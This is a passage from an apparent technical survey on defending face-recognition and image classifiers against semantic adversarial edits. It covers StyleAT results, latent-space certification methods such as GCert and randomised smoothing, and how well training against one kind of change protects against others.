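The defence barely changed accuracy on unaltered pairs. On LFW, both networks went from recognising 99.1% of these pairs to 99.5%. On VGG-Face, ResNet stayed at 100% and RepVGG fell to 99.4%, a difference of one pair. The defence took about four days of computing on eight graphics processors for each network.

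StyleAT appears far more effective when the attacker doesn't know about it. On LFW, DiffPrivate images of strength 6 had a success rate of 11.1% against the defended RepVGG when they were designed for the undefended version, compared with 50.0% when they were designed for the defended one. The experiments tested only attacks that hide a person's identity, not ones that impersonate somebody else.

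#### Did the edited faces still show the same person?

In one study, 181 participants recognised about 85% of unaltered matching pairs, but only 65% after BoundStyle edits at β = 1, 48% at β = 2 and 33% at β = 3. At β = 2, the undefended ResNet did better than people, recognising 71% of pairs on LFW and 60% on VGG-Face. Many of the attack's successes may therefore involve faces that no longer looked like the same person. StyleAT trained the networks on edits of up to β = 3 labelled with the original identity, so it may partly have taught them to match faces that most people would say belong to different people.

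#### Protection against the other attack

StyleAT's success against DiffPrivate suggests that it can protect against attacks it wasn't trained on, but its training does separately cover the faint pixel noise that DiffPrivate adds. In a test with ResNet on LFW, most of the improvement came from resisting this noise. At strength 6, the full method lowered DiffPrivate's success rate by 13.4 points, while training without pixel noise lowered it by only 4.2.

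DOA, an older defence that trains on patches with adversarial patterns, not semantic edits, supports this interpretation. On LFW, it protected ResNet against DiffPrivate about as well as StyleAT did at strengths 4 and 5, but it made the network slightly more vulnerable to BoundStyle at most strengths.

### Proofs over a latent space

A certified defence can also cover attribute changes if its proof is about a range of latent codes instead of pixel values.

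*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCert, which certifies a network's robustness to changes in one attribute at a time. Closing a person's eyes, for example, moves the latent code along a straight line, and GCert checks every image on that line rather than a sample. This requires a direction that changes only one property, and a generator whose images change smoothly along it. For geometric changes such as rotation, GCert's description of the possible images was about 60% tighter than the best earlier one, so it included fewer images that the change could never produce.

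Some methods instead prove a lower limit on the share of images that keep their label, which *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) calls probabilistic robustness. This is less useful against an attacker, because if 2% of the images on a line get the wrong label, the attacker can look for one of them.

Randomised smoothing covers many directions at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add random noise with standard deviation σ to a latent code many times, classify the resulting images and report the most common answer. (This is a different group from the one that studied conditional generators in 2020.) If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no shift shorter than

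R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the reported answer. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, R is 0.23. If each attribute has a standard deviation of 1, the proof covers less than a quarter of an ordinary change to one attribute.

For the proof to cover a change of one full standard deviation with the same probabilities, the noise would need a σ of 0.43. Across 512 attributes, that noise has a typical length of 9.7, compared with 22.6 for the code itself, and a classifier is unlikely to output the same label 99% of the time under so much noise. Adding noise to only a few chosen attributes would make the label more consistent, but the proof would then cover changes to only those attributes.

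Zhang and colleagues also certify how many attributes can change without changing the classifier's answer. They switch each yes-or-no attribute with a fixed probability, say 10%, and again report the most common answer. At 10%, we calculate that this answer must appear more than 94.4% of the time for the proof to cover a switch of any one attribute, 99.4% for any two and 99.93% for any three. With the 15 attributes in their experiment on birds, 79% of the noisy images would have at least one attribute switched. The method can therefore prove something only if the classifier already ignores most attribute changes.

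#### What an imperfect generator leaves out

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator draws only thin frames, a proof about glasses doesn't cover thick ones. It also doesn't cover a photograph that the generator reproduces imperfectly, because the classifier might label the original and the reproduction differently. An attacker could leave the certified range by adding pixel noise to a certified image.

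The directions can also be wrong. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) finds them in already-trained GANs, so it doesn't need to train a generator on labelled changes. But if the "glasses" direction also adds age, the proof covers only the two changes together, not glasses alone. And if the true label changes within the range, a proof that the output stays the same shows that the classifier is wrong on part of that range.

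### Attributes that the designer left out

Training a classifier against one kind of change often gives it little protection against another. The table shows the accuracy of scene classifiers that Poursaeed and colleagues trained with different methods (rows) and attacked in different ways (columns).

| Trained against | Clean images | StyleGAN changes | Pixel noise | Spatial distortion | Changed colours |
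|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN changes | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% |
| Pixel noise | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% |
| Spatial distortion | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% |
| Changed colours | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% |

The three narrower defences left accuracy below 8% against attacks they hadn't trained on, except that training on pixel noise gave 37.9% against changed colours. Training on changes made with StyleGAN protected much better, probably because it covered more kinds of change. The team got this variety by altering different groups of the generator's layers separately.

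However, this tests protection against new attack methods, not new attributes. StyleGAN can already change colours and viewpoints, so the classifier's training probably included changes similar to some of the "unseen" attacks. A stricter test would, for example, train the classifier on changes to age and lighting, then attack it by adding glasses.

Protecting some attributes could make others more useful to an attacker. Suppose five attributes carry 80% of a classifier's squared weight and a sixth carries 10%. If training removes the classifier's reliance on the five and keeps the other weights in the same proportions, the sixth carries half of the remaining squared weight. For an input one standard deviation from the boundary, the change in the sixth attribute needed to flip the label falls from 3.2 to 1.4 standard deviations.

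#### Collecting more varied data

A designer who can't list every attribute could instead collect more varied photographs. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the training set grew. In Dunn and colleagues' test, the EfficientNet, which was also trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, withstood larger changes than the ordinary ResNet-50 at every level of detail. But the two networks also differ in design, so the extra data may not be the reason.

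Gowal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit usually had its own colour in the training set but could have any colour in the test set. A classifier could then learn to recognise a 7 by its colour instead of its shape. Training on generated colour changes gave the highest accuracy, but its advantage shrank as the genuine training colours became more varied.

They also tested the effect of training the generator on data with little variety, using red, green and blue digits and a simple classifier. When the generator had learned from all three colours equally, the classifier reached 88.6% accuracy if trained on random colour changes and 85.1% if trained by searching for the worst change. When 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red, random changes gave only 53.6%, because they rarely included green or blue, while the search still gave 85.0%.

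A search can therefore make good use of an attribute that is rare in the data, but it can't supply one that is missing. If nobody in the training photographs wears glasses, the generator is unlikely to learn to draw them, and the designer will need photographs of people wearing glasses.
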